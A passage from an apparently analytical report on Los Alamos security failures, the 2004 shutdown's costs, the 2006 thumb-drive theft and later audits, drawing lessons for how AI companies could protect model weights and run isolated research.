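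An AI company could apply the same principle by promising not to dismiss staff for a first honest mistake reported within, say, eight hours, while treating deliberate copying and concealment as grounds for dismissal. It should still investigate every report, so that a thief gains little by making one. *The cyber security culture iceberg diagram*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly recommends, as general advice, that people be able to report problems without fear of repercussions.

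### Many secrets on one small device

Before the loss, the government protected a collection of secrets according to its most highly classified item. A drive with thousands of Secret documents therefore needed no more protection than a single Secret page. Officials told the reviewers, Baker and Hamilton, that the Secret label on the missing drives was correct, and the two had no reason to disagree. But they thought the label didn't reflect the amount of material, which had changed the nature of the risk.

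The bulk of paper records had limited this risk without any special rule. A million printed pages weigh about five tonnes, so a thief would have to choose a few documents or make many trips past the guards. A thief who takes a drive can carry everything out in one trip without knowing which pages matter. A careless employee can also lose the whole collection at once.

Baker and Hamilton recommended classifying such collections by their combined sensitivity and encrypting them. Encryption would have made the 2000 loss much less serious if the key was not kept with the drives, but it would not have stopped a team member who had the key. They also suggested that the team could receive data in the field over secure communications, which would avoid carrying drives but make an emergency response depend on a working link.

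### Model weights on a pocket drive

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. That is about 2,500 times as much data as Lee moved and would fill more than 13,000 of his 150-megabyte tapes, but it fits on one pocket drive today.

Copying is also much faster. Lee's downloads took nearly 40 hours. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second could store the 2-terabyte model in about 33 minutes. If engineers compressed each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality, the copy would shrink to 500 gigabytes and take about eight minutes. A weekly list of suspicious users, like the one NADIR produced, would reach the auditors long after the thief had left, so the system would have to block the copy or raise an alarm within minutes.

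Someone who steals half of a document collection, such as the emergency team's files, gets half of the secrets, but half of a model's weights will not run. When a company has to move or back up a model on drives, it can therefore encrypt the file, split it into ten parts of 200 gigabytes, and give the parts to different custodians. Losing one drive would then be only an inconvenience. Splitting the file does not protect the model while it runs, because the computer needs all the weights together.

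Research notes and training code need the opposite treatment because each file may be useful alone. A competitor with a whole folder of minor notes could work out how to repeat a training run. The company should protect a shared folder or backup drive according to what a thief could do with everything on it.

An AI company can also keep the number of drives small. Los Alamos had to track 65,000 devices, but a company that allowed model weights on only 20 numbered drives could check them all each morning in a few minutes. The check would miss unapproved drives, such as the flash drive an employee used at Los Alamos in 2006.

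## The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos and the everyday cost of classified research

After two hard drives went missing in 2000, Los Alamos put bar codes on its portable storage devices so that staff could count them. In July 2004 the records listed two classified disks that nobody could find, and the laboratory's director stopped almost all work. Work did not fully return to normal until May 2005.

The shutdown was a single event with several causes, and it probably cost between $121 million and $370 million. Classified research also imposes everyday burdens, such as months of waiting for a clearance, even in years when nothing goes wrong. A company deciding whether to train AI models in isolation should worry more about these everyday burdens.

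### Bar codes for disks that never existed

Staff reported the two disks missing on 7 July 2004. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. The director, Pete Nanos, stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July and all other work at the laboratory the next day, except for activities he considered critical.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the shutdown in *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). According to the report, laboratory officials said that employees had ignored procedures in both incidents and then tried to cover them up. Employees had entered inventory numbers for the two disks, which were never made, and then falsified the records to hide the mistake. The FBI agreed that nothing was missing, as Associated Press' *Critical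 Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005) reported. NNSA still paid the University of California only $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million fee for the year, the largest cut it had ever imposed on a national laboratory.

Concealment made a small problem much worse, as the three-week silence had in 2000. An early admission would probably have shown within days that no secrets were at risk. The laboratory could also have prevented the error by issuing a bar code only after a second person had seen the finished disk.

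Safety problems, as well as the supposedly missing disks, led to the shutdown. Los Alamos had 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. NNSA had considered inattention to safety a greater problem than the disks, according to a written statement by its second-in-command, Jerry Paul, in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). Treating the whole cost of the shutdown as a cost of secrecy would therefore be misleading.

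### Ten months of restarting

In the days after the shutdown, managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level. Urgent work at any level could continue under special NNSA supervision.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | All by 18 August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | All by 16 December 2004 |
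| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified removable media | 78 per cent by 3 February 2005 |

Before low-risk work could resume, every employee had to meet individually with a supervisor and complete reading and training. For riskier work, each group had to assess itself and satisfy a review board, and then the director and NNSA's local manager had to approve the restart. Work with removable media also needed the deputy energy secretary's approval.

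According to GAO, the reviews found 430 safety and security issues that staff had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait. At the House hearing in May 2005, Paul's statement put the total at nearly 2,500, and the subcommittee's chairman put it at almost 4,000. GAO's count is the most precise, but the number of issues is a poor guide to how serious they were. After three workers repairing a waste tank were exposed to plutonium in March 2005, Paul told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that staff had signed off about three of the fixes relevant to that facility without making them.

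The most useful security result was a large reduction in the number of disks. Los Alamos cut its classified removable media from more than 80,000 pieces in late 2003 to about 35,000 before the shutdown and 20,000 during it, by moving the data to classified networks and destroying the originals. Specialist custodians took charge of the rest in 20 central libraries and counted them every day. The laboratory planned to expand its classified network and get below 5,000 pieces. Having fewer disks reduced the chances of losses and false alarms, but moving the data put more of the secrets on a network that many people used.

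### What fell behind

The shutdown affected weapons programmes most, because much of their work was in the high-risk group. The final design review for a refurbished version of the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, was three months late. A large X-ray machine for photographing mock weapons as they implode fell six months behind schedule. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, at $75,000 each, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying one of the parts. Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, finished two safety studies about three and six months late, mainly because the information it needed was on removable media.

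Almost all the programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to their managers. They did this partly by cancelling less important tests and leaving less time to study the results of others. With less time for analysis, an unexpected result could have delayed a delivery, but the laboratory told GAO that tests had so far matched its predictions.

The effect on computing is the most relevant to AI. The supercomputers kept running, and Livermore and other laboratories could still use them, but Los Alamos scientists could not do classified computing for two months. As a result, the simulation programme missed three of its 13 milestones for fiscal 2004. It reached them in November 2004 and March 2005, after staff regularly worked overtime and managers put longer-term projects at risk. In the meantime, the programme finished a review of its software quality.

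### Why the estimates differ by a factor of three

The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, and NNSA put it at no more than $370 million. Both had to estimate because, for the first five months, employees did not record the hours they spent on shutdown tasks.

The laboratory asked managers what share of each unit's work fell into each risk level, and counted only the labour cost of the work that had not yet resumed. NNSA could not verify those shares, so it counted a unit's entire labour cost until all of its activities had restarted. GAO illustrates the difference with an imaginary unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour, 40 per cent of it on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk and 10 per cent on high-risk. When only the high-risk work is still suspended, the laboratory's method gives a cost of $1,000 a day and NNSA's gives $10,000.

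The laboratory and NNSA also disagreed about how to count support costs, such as management and administration. The laboratory counted these costs only for the time when support staff could not do their normal work. NNSA added a full share of support costs for every programme it counted as stopped, which in fiscal 2004 meant another 83 cents for each dollar of labour.

| Millions of dollars | Laboratory | NNSA |
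|---|---|---|
| Labour on research programmes | 74 | 196 |
| Support costs | 23 | 154 |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

GAO accepted neither the laboratory's estimate nor NNSA's. The laboratory's was too low, since including full support costs alone would have raised it to about $155 million, and it also left out the four months or more that 15 members of the review board had spent on the restart. NNSA officials said their own estimate was too high because many people had returned to work long before their units counted as open. Neither estimate included the later cost of fixing the 3,047 remaining issues. NNSA asked the laboratory to reconstruct employees' hours from October 2004, but dropped the request after hearing that this would take about 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million.

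Better timesheets would not have shown how much research the laboratory lost, because some scientists used the shutdown to write papers or finish low-risk projects they had been putting off. According to GAO, NNSA told its laboratories and plants in March 2006 to set up separate cost codes whenever they stop work.

Los Alamos was spending about $2 billion a year, or $5.5 million a day. The lower estimate of the shutdown's cost therefore equals about 22 days of the laboratory's spending, and the upper estimate about 68 days. The government paid most of the bill, although NNSA said it intended to refuse to pay $14.3 million. An AI company would have to pay for a similar shutdown itself.

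A narrower response cost far less. On 23 July 2004, the deputy energy secretary ordered every site in the department to stop using its most sensitive removable media until it had counted them. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks. The sites other than Los Alamos reported total costs of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia. GAO couldn't verify these figures, and Livermore and Sandia didn't have to investigate two missing disks, as Los Alamos did. Still, the gap is so wide that most of the cost at Los Alamos probably came from extending the shutdown to the whole laboratory and reviewing its safety. A company that loses track of a drive could stop only the work that uses drives until it has counted them.

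### Waiting for a clearance

Clearance delays are the best-measured everyday burden of classified research. In early 2018, when the government had a large backlog, Energy Department contractors waited an average of 385 days for a Top Secret clearance, the equivalent of a Q, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. The site's *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year* (2022) reported that the department's average had fallen to 105 days by early 2022. It then rose, and ClearanceJobs gives a range of 144 to 174 days for fiscal 2024.

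Secret clearances are faster, taking 96 days in early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). But a weapons researcher needs a Q clearance even for access to Secret Restricted Data.

Defence contractors may be a closer comparison for a private company. ClearanceJobs reported that in 2026 their employees were waiting 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Of those days, 126 came after the investigation, while officials decided whether to grant the clearance. The government-wide average was 205 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*.

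Most of these averages understate the wait because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. A later GAO review found errors in the official data for mid-2024, including some in the Energy Department's figures, and found that the official definition leaves part of the application stage unmeasured.

The average background investigation for the most sensitive jobs recently shortened from 157 days to 60, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*. The council also estimates that about 80 per cent of the people the government vets can start work after a preliminary decision. But that estimate includes many jobs that involve no secrets, and a researcher who starts early may have to do unclassified work for months.

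### Approved rooms and missing search engines

People with clearances also need an approved place to work. In March 2026 an industry representative told the government's advisory committee on industrial security that facility approvals were taking 12 to 18 months (NISPPAC, 2026). Approval of classified computer systems took an average of 64 days. Since January 2026, defence contractors that follow the government's procedures have been able to approve their own open-storage areas, where secret material can be kept outside a safe.

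The same minutes contain one of the few dollar figures for time lost to security procedures. A Pentagon official said that an Air Force trial had cut the time needed to grant access to certain intelligence by 60 to 80 per cent and recovered about $100 million a year in billable contractor work. This figure covers people waiting for one special kind of access, not weapons researchers, but it shows that small delays can add up to large sums when they affect many people.

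Poorly designed rules can waste time even in an approved room. At Los Alamos, for example, staff could not finish programs that ran longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Baker and Hamilton thought some of the rule changes behind such cases were reactions to pressure from the press or Congress. A locked and alarmed room approved for unattended classified computers would have solved this problem, so isolation need not cause it.

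Other everyday delays are harder to avoid. A programmer on a classified network can't search the web, post an error message on a public forum or let a vendor's engineer log in to help. The programmer can look up the answer on an unclassified computer, but then has to retype it or send it across the boundary. If this adds five minutes ten times a day, the programmer loses about a tenth of an eight-hour day. Support staff also have to maintain two copies of the software, one on each side of the boundary, and anything leaving the classified side has to wait for review.

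These losses are much harder to measure than clearance delays because timesheets don't record things like a web search that somebody could not do. Employees' opinions are a poor substitute for measurements. According to GAO, a 2001 report to the managers of Los Alamos found that employees considered excessive safety, security and environmental rules an obstacle to their scientific work. The report did not separate the effect of security rules from that of the other two. Some of the rules employees resented were also meant to prevent injuries like the one in the laser laboratory.

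### Morale and hiring

Baker and Hamilton considered the most worrying known consequence of the missing drives in 2000 to be the "devastating effect on the morale and productivity" of Los Alamos. Staff described FBI agents and crime-scene tape in their workplace, and said some colleagues had taken out second mortgages to pay for lawyers. One employee described the result of the emphasis on punishment as "Zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ." Another said it had driven away half of the computing scientists in three years.

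These comments came from two anonymous discussions on one day, during a criminal investigation, and the report includes no personnel records to support the claim about computing scientists. They are good evidence that a security investigation can badly disrupt research, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary week on a classified network is like.

The 2004 shutdown caused similar anger. Scientists started a blog criticising Nanos, which led to a petition for his removal in February 2005. Not all of them blamed him. One contributor wrote, "Nanos is not the problem. He is our punishment," and a congressman quoted this to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

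Recent staffing figures are less alarming. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) examined the contractors that run NNSA's laboratories, factories and test site. At six of these sites, between 5 and 12 per cent of staff left each year from fiscal 2018 to 2023, about the same rate as in the federal government as a whole. The contractors generally met their staffing plans, and candidates accepted 80 to 93 per cent of job offers.

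These figures cover only people who took a job or at least received an offer, so they omit engineers who never applied because of the rules on phones and foreign graduates who could not get a clearance. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Security Administration Faces Personnel Shortage* (2012), an earlier GAO review found that bans on mobile phones, email and social media in secure areas put NNSA at a disadvantage with younger candidates, and that many qualified people from the top technical programmes were not US citizens.

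All six contractors told GAO they had trouble competing on pay and benefits, and one said private companies can offer bonuses and stock options. Two said they could not offer as much remote work as their competitors, partly because some of the work was classified. A rich AI company would not have the same difficulty with pay, because it could compensate researchers for working in a sealed building with money or shares that a government contractor can't offer.

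### Can isolated laboratories still do leading work?

Defenders of the laboratories can reply that the labs remain among the world's leaders in simulation. The labs have assessed the country's warheads since 1992 without a nuclear test, and Livermore's rapid antibody redesign probably ran on a classified machine. Despite their criticism, Baker and Hamilton concluded that the laboratories had on the whole managed the tension between science and secrecy well for decades.

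This is good evidence that excellent computing research is possible behind an air gap, but weaker evidence that isolation does little to hinder it. Outsiders can't examine most of the classified results, and some of the most celebrated public ones, including a prize-winning tsunami system, came from El Capitan's open phase. No American laboratory designs nuclear weapons on an open network, so there is no open counterpart to compare with the isolated ones.

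The weapons laboratories also have unusually patient customers. When Los Alamos shut down, the first refurbished W76 was not due until September 2007, more than three years later. The programme could lose three months on its design review and still expect to deliver on time. If an AI company lost three months, a competitor might release a better model in that time.

### Which costs AI research would feel most

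Short delays would matter more in AI research because the experiments are often short. A physicist preparing a two-week simulation can wait until the next working day for a new software package, as users at Livermore usually do. An AI researcher who hopes to try four ideas in a day loses the whole day if the first one needs a missing package. The company could reduce these delays by copying large software collections in advance, including packages that nobody has requested.

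Clearance delays would be especially harmful to a growing company. If new researchers had to wait 160 days to enter the isolated site, a laboratory of constant size that replaces 10 per cent of its staff each year would have about 4 per cent of its researchers waiting at any time. A company that doubles its research staff every year would have about 26 per cent waiting. A company with no government secrets could set its own entry rules and admit people sooner, but it would know less about them.

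Limits on foreign colleagues would also hurt more in AI, because many of the leading researchers come from China. The magnet laboratory at Los Alamos is a small example of what such limits can interrupt. It admits visiting scientists from around the world, and during the shutdown it had to fly several groups home, some of them from foreign universities. Limits on publication would probably matter less to an AI company, because it already has commercial reasons to keep its best training methods secret.

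### What AI coding tools could change

AI coding tools inside the isolated system, or enclave, could recover some of the time that programmers lose by working there. A capable model can explain an error message, describe how a library works, or write a short program to replace a package that nobody has imported. It can also adapt code to the older software versions that isolated networks often have. Los Alamos has already put OpenAI models on Venado, one of its classified machines, and an AI company would have its own model inside from the start. Staff would still have to bring in manuals and security notices published after the model's training data ends.

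These tools would not speed up background checks or admit foreign researchers, and a company that had people review outgoing files would still have to wait for them. Faster programming would make such waits a larger part of the job. Suppose a researcher needs six hours to write and test a change, then two hours to get the results out. If an AI tool cuts the writing and testing to one hour, the job takes three hours instead of eight, but two of those three are spent waiting. At that point the company would gain more from hiring extra reviewers than from a better coding tool.

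## The 2006 thumb-drive case: an approved system that did not match its approval

In July 2006, a little over a year after Los Alamos recovered from its shutdown, an archivist copied classified files from a laboratory computer to a flash drive, put the drive and a stack of printouts in her backpack, and took them home. The laboratory did not notice. The government had approved the computer system in the room where she worked, but the written plan it approved left out several devices there, and the approving officials did not inspect such systems in person.

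### From the vault to a bedroom drawer

Jessica Quintana, then 22, held a Q clearance and worked for Information Assets Management, a subcontractor that was scanning old classified documents into a searchable archive. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2007), she admitted that on 27 July 2006 she printed classified pages at the laboratory and copied other classified files to a one-gigabyte flash drive. That drive could have held all 806 megabytes of weapons files that Wen Ho Lee had stored on several tapes.

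On 17 October, police searched Quintana's home in a drug investigation of her roommate and found the drive in a desk drawer, 82 days after she had filled it. They also found several hundred pages of what looked like laboratory documents, which the FBI seized three days later. Her contract at Los Alamos had expired a few weeks before the search, according to The UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper at the University of California, San Diego.

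Accounts differ on how much she took. *Former Los Alamos Worker Gets Probation* (Fonseca, 2007) reported about 200 pages of paper. According to the magazine Diverse, the government's notice of violation listed 1,219 pages and a dozen data devices, and classed 1,001 of the pages and four of the devices as Secret. Congressman Ed Whitfield held up a stack of 1,588 pages at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Security Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007). His figure included files on the flash drive, which probably explains most of the difference from Fonseca's.

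Quintana pleaded guilty in May 2007 to the unauthorised removal and retention of classified material, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $100,000 fine. In December a magistrate gave her two years' probation and refused the Energy Department's request for $384,150 in restitution. According to Fonseca, Quintana's lawyer said she had taken the documents home to catch up on work. That is plausible because the scanning project was due to end within weeks, but it doesn't explain why she still had the files in October. She told the court she had known security was lax and had taken advantage of it.

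The charge did not allege that she had given the files to anyone. Gregory Friedman, the department's Inspector General, nevertheless warned Congress in his *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (2007) that the full extent of the damage might never be known. He was also disturbed that local police had made the discovery by accident, during an investigation unrelated to the laboratory.

### Open ports and unlocked racks

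The Energy Secretary asked Friedman's office to find out what had gone wrong. Its staff interviewed more than 80 people and examined the vault-type room where Quintana had worked. Their findings are in the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The public version has many deletions, including the findings on how Quintana got her clearance.

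The room held classified rack-mounted computers, a library of removable media and a large store of paper documents. Nobody had disabled or secured any of the USB or FireWire ports on the rack computers, so anyone who could reach them could plug in a drive and copy files. Laboratory staff had discussed this danger in March and April 2006, when members of a computer discussion group exchanged emails about the lack of a common way to control such ports. One wrote that it would be a "simple matter" to plug in a recording device. Staff in some offices had covered the ports with tamper-evident tape, and staff in others had disabled them with software.

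An unclassified computer in the same room also had working ports and internet access. Someone could therefore have carried files across the air gap on a flash drive and sent them anywhere in the world without leaving the room.

Locked racks would probably have stopped the electronic copying. The laboratory had bought racks with locks after a security scare in 2002, but managers later decided that racks inside vaults and vault-type rooms could stay unlocked if their computers contained no removable media. This was a mistake, because someone could still plug a blank drive into an open port and copy files to it.

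### The printer and the missing equipment

Quintana's job was to scan and index documents, which did not require printing. The laboratory still gave her access to a fast classified printer, as it usually did for every user of the system. The printer produced double-sided pages, the same format as many of those found in her home. Colleagues said the room was so noisy that they would not have heard the printer running.

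The room's approved security plan did not include the printer, three scanners that the subcontractor had brought, a government-owned scanner, or an unclassified computer that nobody seemed to use. The person who installed one of the scanners did not consider it a risk, and so did not test it, tell superiors or update the plan, although laboratory policy required all three steps.

Contradictory rules made these omissions more likely. The subcontract required the company to supply its own scanners, while NNSA policy banned privately owned equipment from classified networks. One laboratory official had told security officers to list only peripherals that cost more than a certain amount. Another said they had to list everything except small items, such as a mouse or keyboard, that could not store data. The first official attributed the advice to someone at NNSA, who denied giving it. Price is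 also a poor guide to a device's risk, since someone can carry out more data on a cheap flash drive than on an expensive scanner.

### Officers who supervised themselves

Each classified system had a security officer, who was supposed to check that its administrators followed the rules. In this room, one person did both jobs. The administrator who had set up the scanning operation let Quintana and several colleagues reach the classified computers, sometimes to restart them, although they were not authorized to do so. Because people were often around the racks, nobody was likely to notice one of them inserting a drive.

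The arrangement was common. When the laboratory asked its organisations how many people held both roles, about 80 per cent of the organisations replied, and 62 per cent of the people they identified could have been supervising their own work. The laboratory relied on these people to report their own mistakes, though the figure does not show that they abused their position.

A more senior officer was supposed to oversee the administrators, but was responsible for a network with about 150 active users spread over 22 square miles. The officer rarely visited this room, did not know about the scanning project, and had passed almost all of the work to deputies whom the officer described as inexperienced. The laboratory's computer security staff said that the rules did not require separate people for the two jobs and that there was not enough money for them. They based their reading of the rules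 on a department manual from August 1999, which conflicted with newer NNSA guidance.

An AI company could easily repeat this arrangement, because the engineers who build a training cluster usually understand its security best. They can write the plan, but someone who does not report to them should check that the machines match it.

### An order that never became policy

The reforms that followed the Lee case in 1999 included an order to control computer ports that people could use to download files. Officials passed the order on to the laboratories under the department's Albuquerque office, including Los Alamos, but neither the department nor NNSA wrote it into their general computer security policy. Los Alamos disabled some devices but left many others enabled.

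A one-time order can correct existing machines, but it does little for those that staff buy later unless someone also changes the rules for installing and approving them. USB flash drives came on the market only after the order, and by 2006 they were cheap and common. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, the department's policies for classified systems had not changed since 1999.

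### One hour per classified operation

Los Alamos had more than 2,700 classified computing operations, including 139 vault-type rooms. The local NNSA office had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time employees to review them, or one for every 1,800 operations. A full-time employee works roughly 1,800 hours a year, so the office had about an hour a year to review each operation, including the time needed to read its security plan.

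The reviewers gave priority to the plans and did not visit the rooms. Friedman told Congress that the laboratory's own security officials did not visit them either. A separate Energy Department office normally inspected classified systems in detail every two years, but it had not inspected those at Los Alamos for about four years. Its officials blamed the 2004 shutdown, other work for the department, and a pause while the new contractor took over.

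Accreditation at Los Alamos had come to depend almost entirely on reviewing the plan, so the official who accepted the remaining risk did not know what that risk was. A reviewer can tell from a plan whether its controls would be adequate if staff followed them, but has to be in the room to see an unlocked rack, an unlisted scanner or an archivist restarting a classified computer.

Visiting every operation would have taken many more staff, but visiting a sample would not. Three unannounced visits a week to randomly chosen vault-type rooms would have given the reviewers about a 65 per cent chance of reaching Quintana's room at least once during the roughly 48 weeks of the scanning project. At roughly two visits a week for each full-time reviewer, this would have required about one and a half reviewers.

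A visit alone might not have been enough. Other system administrators had helped test the room's security plan in June 2006, a month before Quintana copied the files, and had missed the unlisted equipment and the danger of keeping classified and unclassified computers together. They may have been too used to such rooms to notice anything odd. An outside inspector with the approved equipment list would have had a better chance of spotting the problems.

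The overdue inspection began at about the time of the police search. Glenn Podonsky, who ran the office responsible for it, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the laboratory received its lowest set of security and emergency ratings since 1999. More than 25,000 unclassified workstations had no accreditation. He said the ratings were low partly because his inspectors now used more demanding tests, and that the laboratory's plutonium and enriched uranium were adequately protected.

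### Penalties and the compliance order

A new contractor, Los Alamos National Security, had been running the laboratory for eight weeks when Quintana took the files. Many of the weaknesses dated from when the University of California ran it, so the government sought to penalize both. In July 2007 it proposed $3 million for the university and $300,000 for the new contractor, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). The university's penalty was the highest the department had ever assessed, Government Technology reported.

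The university replied that it had already taken steps such as reducing the number of removable drives. According to The UCSD Guardian, NNSA said this reply showed "a fundamental and disturbing misunderstanding" of security. NNSA had a point, because fewer official drives would not have stopped someone from bringing in another. In December the university settled for $2.8 million and accepted responsibility, according to NNSA (2007). The settlement was less than half of what the university had lost from its 2004 fee.

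The case also affected NNSA's leadership. Its head, Linton Brooks, resigned in January 2007. His temporary successor, Thomas D'Agostino, acknowledged in *Testimony on "Security at Los Alamos National Laboratory"* (2007) that the Energy Secretary's dissatisfaction with security at Los Alamos was one of the main reasons for the change.

The Secretary also used his powers under the Atomic Energy Act to order repairs. The Department of Energy's *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures* (2007) listed 14 actions, with fines of up to $100,000 a day for missing them. The contractor had to:

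- analyse every computer and information security deficiency recorded since 1999;
- inspect people as they entered and left vault-type rooms;
- open a "Super Vault-Type Room", where several groups could keep their classified material under the same controls;
- obtain new accreditation for every classified system by 12 December 2008;
- have people from outside the laboratory check the work.

The new contractor's analysis named Quintana's deliberate violation of at least 11 security requirements as the direct cause. The department agreed that she had broken the rules but thought proper management attention could have prevented the incident. Both explanations are consistent with the evidence, since eleven rules can fail together if they all depend on one person's cooperation. The order criticised the laboratory for relying on administrative controls, such as instructions, instead of engineered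 ones, such as a disabled port or a locked rack.

AI companies should also prefer engineered controls for model weights, since a single forbidden copy can give away the whole model.

### Fifty-seven incidents and 4,472 items

GAO counted 57 security incidents at Los Alamos between October 2002 and June 2007 that compromised or might have compromised classified information, an average of one a month. The department put 37 of them in its most serious category. Of the other 20, nine involved the confirmed or suspected disclosure of Secret information and 11 involved that of Confidential information.

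The total includes possible losses as well as proven ones. In one of the most serious incidents, the laboratory could not find nine pieces of removable media during a move in 2003, and the department concluded that staff had probably destroyed them earlier. The total would not have included Quintana's case if the police had not searched her home.

Laboratory officials pointed out that incidents had fallen since 2005, when there were 18 (Government Executive, *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security*, 2008). GAO replied that the period was too short to show whether the decline would last. The decline could also mean that people had become less likely to report incidents, a danger that Baker and Hamilton had raised in 2000.

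The laboratory's progress was clearer in reducing the amount of material it had to protect. By early 2008 it had destroyed an estimated 1.4 million old classified documents and reduced its vaults and vault-type rooms from 142 to 114. It had also cut the number of electronic items it had to account for individually from 87,000 to 4,472. Laboratory officials listed that last reduction among the improvements made since June 2006, but much of it probably happened earlier, because GAO's review of the 2004 shutdown had reported only about 20,000 pieces of removable media left.

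### Whether the repairs lasted

Before the contractor had finished the actions in the order, GAO auditors warned in a second report titled *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) that those actions were only short-term and that the contractor's fee did not sufficiently reward lasting improvement. In August 2008 the Inspector General published an audit of how the whole department accredited its classified systems. The audit found problems like those at Los Alamos in 2006 and a risk of "similar diversions", according to Government Executive's *Energy told to tighten cybersecurity policies* (2008).

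The next test was the most informative because it followed the new round of accreditation. Between November 2008 and July 2009, GAO auditors examined five important systems on the Los Alamos classified network, which had more than 3,900 computers and other devices and about 3,800 users. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) reports that the laboratory had obtained new accreditation for all its classified systems, as the Secretary had ordered, but the five security plans still did not cover some technical controls in which the auditors found weaknesses. The auditors' tests also revealed numerous vulnerabilities that the laboratory's tests had missed.

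Several of the problems resembled those of 2006. Users had more access than their jobs required, and computers had unneeded functions switched on. The laboratory had identified 104 weaknesses in the five systems but had not yet made plans to correct them. Its central computer security group could not force the separate divisions to follow its rules. The local NNSA office now had two people overseeing computer security. NNSA officials told GAO that the office needed four, but its manager disagreed.

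The laboratory also had no list of the classified documents on the network and did not mark files with their classification. It could count its 4,472 electronic items, but it did not know how many classified files were on the network or whether people were misusing them. GAO noted that the laboratory had isolated the network from outside access, but warned that a knowledgeable insider could exploit the weaknesses.

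NNSA replied that the laboratory had improved. The auditors had not tested the latest corrections, and a separate classified report details the weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous they were. The 2009 findings still show that a laboratory can replace every approval on schedule without making its machines match the plans.

Money was part of the problem. Los Alamos spent about $433 million on its classified network from 2001 to 2008, in 2009 dollars, about three-quarters of it on supercomputing. The core security programme received $45 million, or 10 per cent, slightly less than the $48 million spent expanding the network so that staff could stop using disks. In 2008 the laboratory asked for $27 million to secure its classified and unclassified computers and received $18 million. NNSA said the request exceeded the money available.

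An AI company could inventory its weights much more easily than Los Alamos could inventory its documents. The laboratory had decades of documents on its network, while a company may have a few hundred checkpoints of its most valuable model. The company could record the location of every complete copy and use software to search for any others. The search would also have to cover compressed and renamed copies, and it would be of little help in tracking research notes, which are as numerous and scattered as the laboratory's documents.

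The next public audit, *Management of Los Alamos National Laboratory's Cyber Security Program* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2013), was more favourable. Schneidmiller reported that the laboratory had taken significant steps to protect its computers but that important weaknesses remained. A spokeswoman for the Inspector General confirmed that some of these weaknesses affected classified systems.

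The public record since 2013 does not show whether the laboratory fixed its remaining problems. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Los Alamos National Laboratory's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2023) covered only unclassified systems, and the department released nothing but the title. No public audit up to 2026 seems to have examined the classified network in as much detail as GAO did in 2009. The laboratory may have fixed the problems, or the evidence of them may be secret.

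### The records of Livermore and Sandia

Auditors had found similar weaknesses at the other two weapons laboratories, according to earlier reviews listed in an appendix to the Department of Energy Inspector General's 2006 inquiry. In 2003, three years after Los Alamos lost two of its emergency search team's drives, Livermore had not carried out required inventories of its own team's classified computers and media. It had also not entered a classified hard drive in its tracking system, and it still listed six classified computers that it had sent to other sites.

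A later audit found that Livermore had not set up adequate security controls for some of its classified systems, according to Security Magazine's *Report Says Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Needs More Cyber Security*. The auditors also said the lab had failed to get approval from the proper federal officials first. An NNSA spokesman said nobody had compromised any classified information.

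Auditors checked the records of 182 departing Sandia employees in 2006 and found that 47 had not completed the required security paperwork. The year before, Los Alamos had failed to follow its departure procedures for more than 40 per cent of a sample of 305. The two rates are not directly comparable because the samples measured slightly different things. In 2001, GAO had found that managers at Los Alamos and Sandia could give hundreds of people long-term access to everything in a vault or computer system without a specific reason for each person.

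These are weaknesses in procedure, and neither laboratory has a publicly known loss comparable to the Lee or Quintana cases. Los Alamos also received far more attention. By January 2007, one House subcommittee had held 11 hearings on Los Alamos security in eight years. Auditors who visit a laboratory more often will find more faults there. Some of the causes, such as the missing policy on ports, affected the whole department, and after the 2006 case the deputy energy secretary ordered every site with a classified computer system to review its controls.

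Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, wanted GAO to consider whether much of the classified work at Los Alamos should move to another laboratory. He suggested Sandia, where he thought employees and managers were more willing to take Congress's advice. The public audits do not directly compare the two laboratories' classified computers, so they cannot show whether the files would have been safer at Sandia.

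## The Atomic Energy Act and the powers private AI developers lack

In 2007, the Department of Energy issued a compliance order under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that told the Los Alamos contractor to repair its security. The Act also gives the government unusual control over weapons information and the people who handle it. An AI company has to rely on contracts, employment law and trade-secret law instead.

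### Information that is secret from the start

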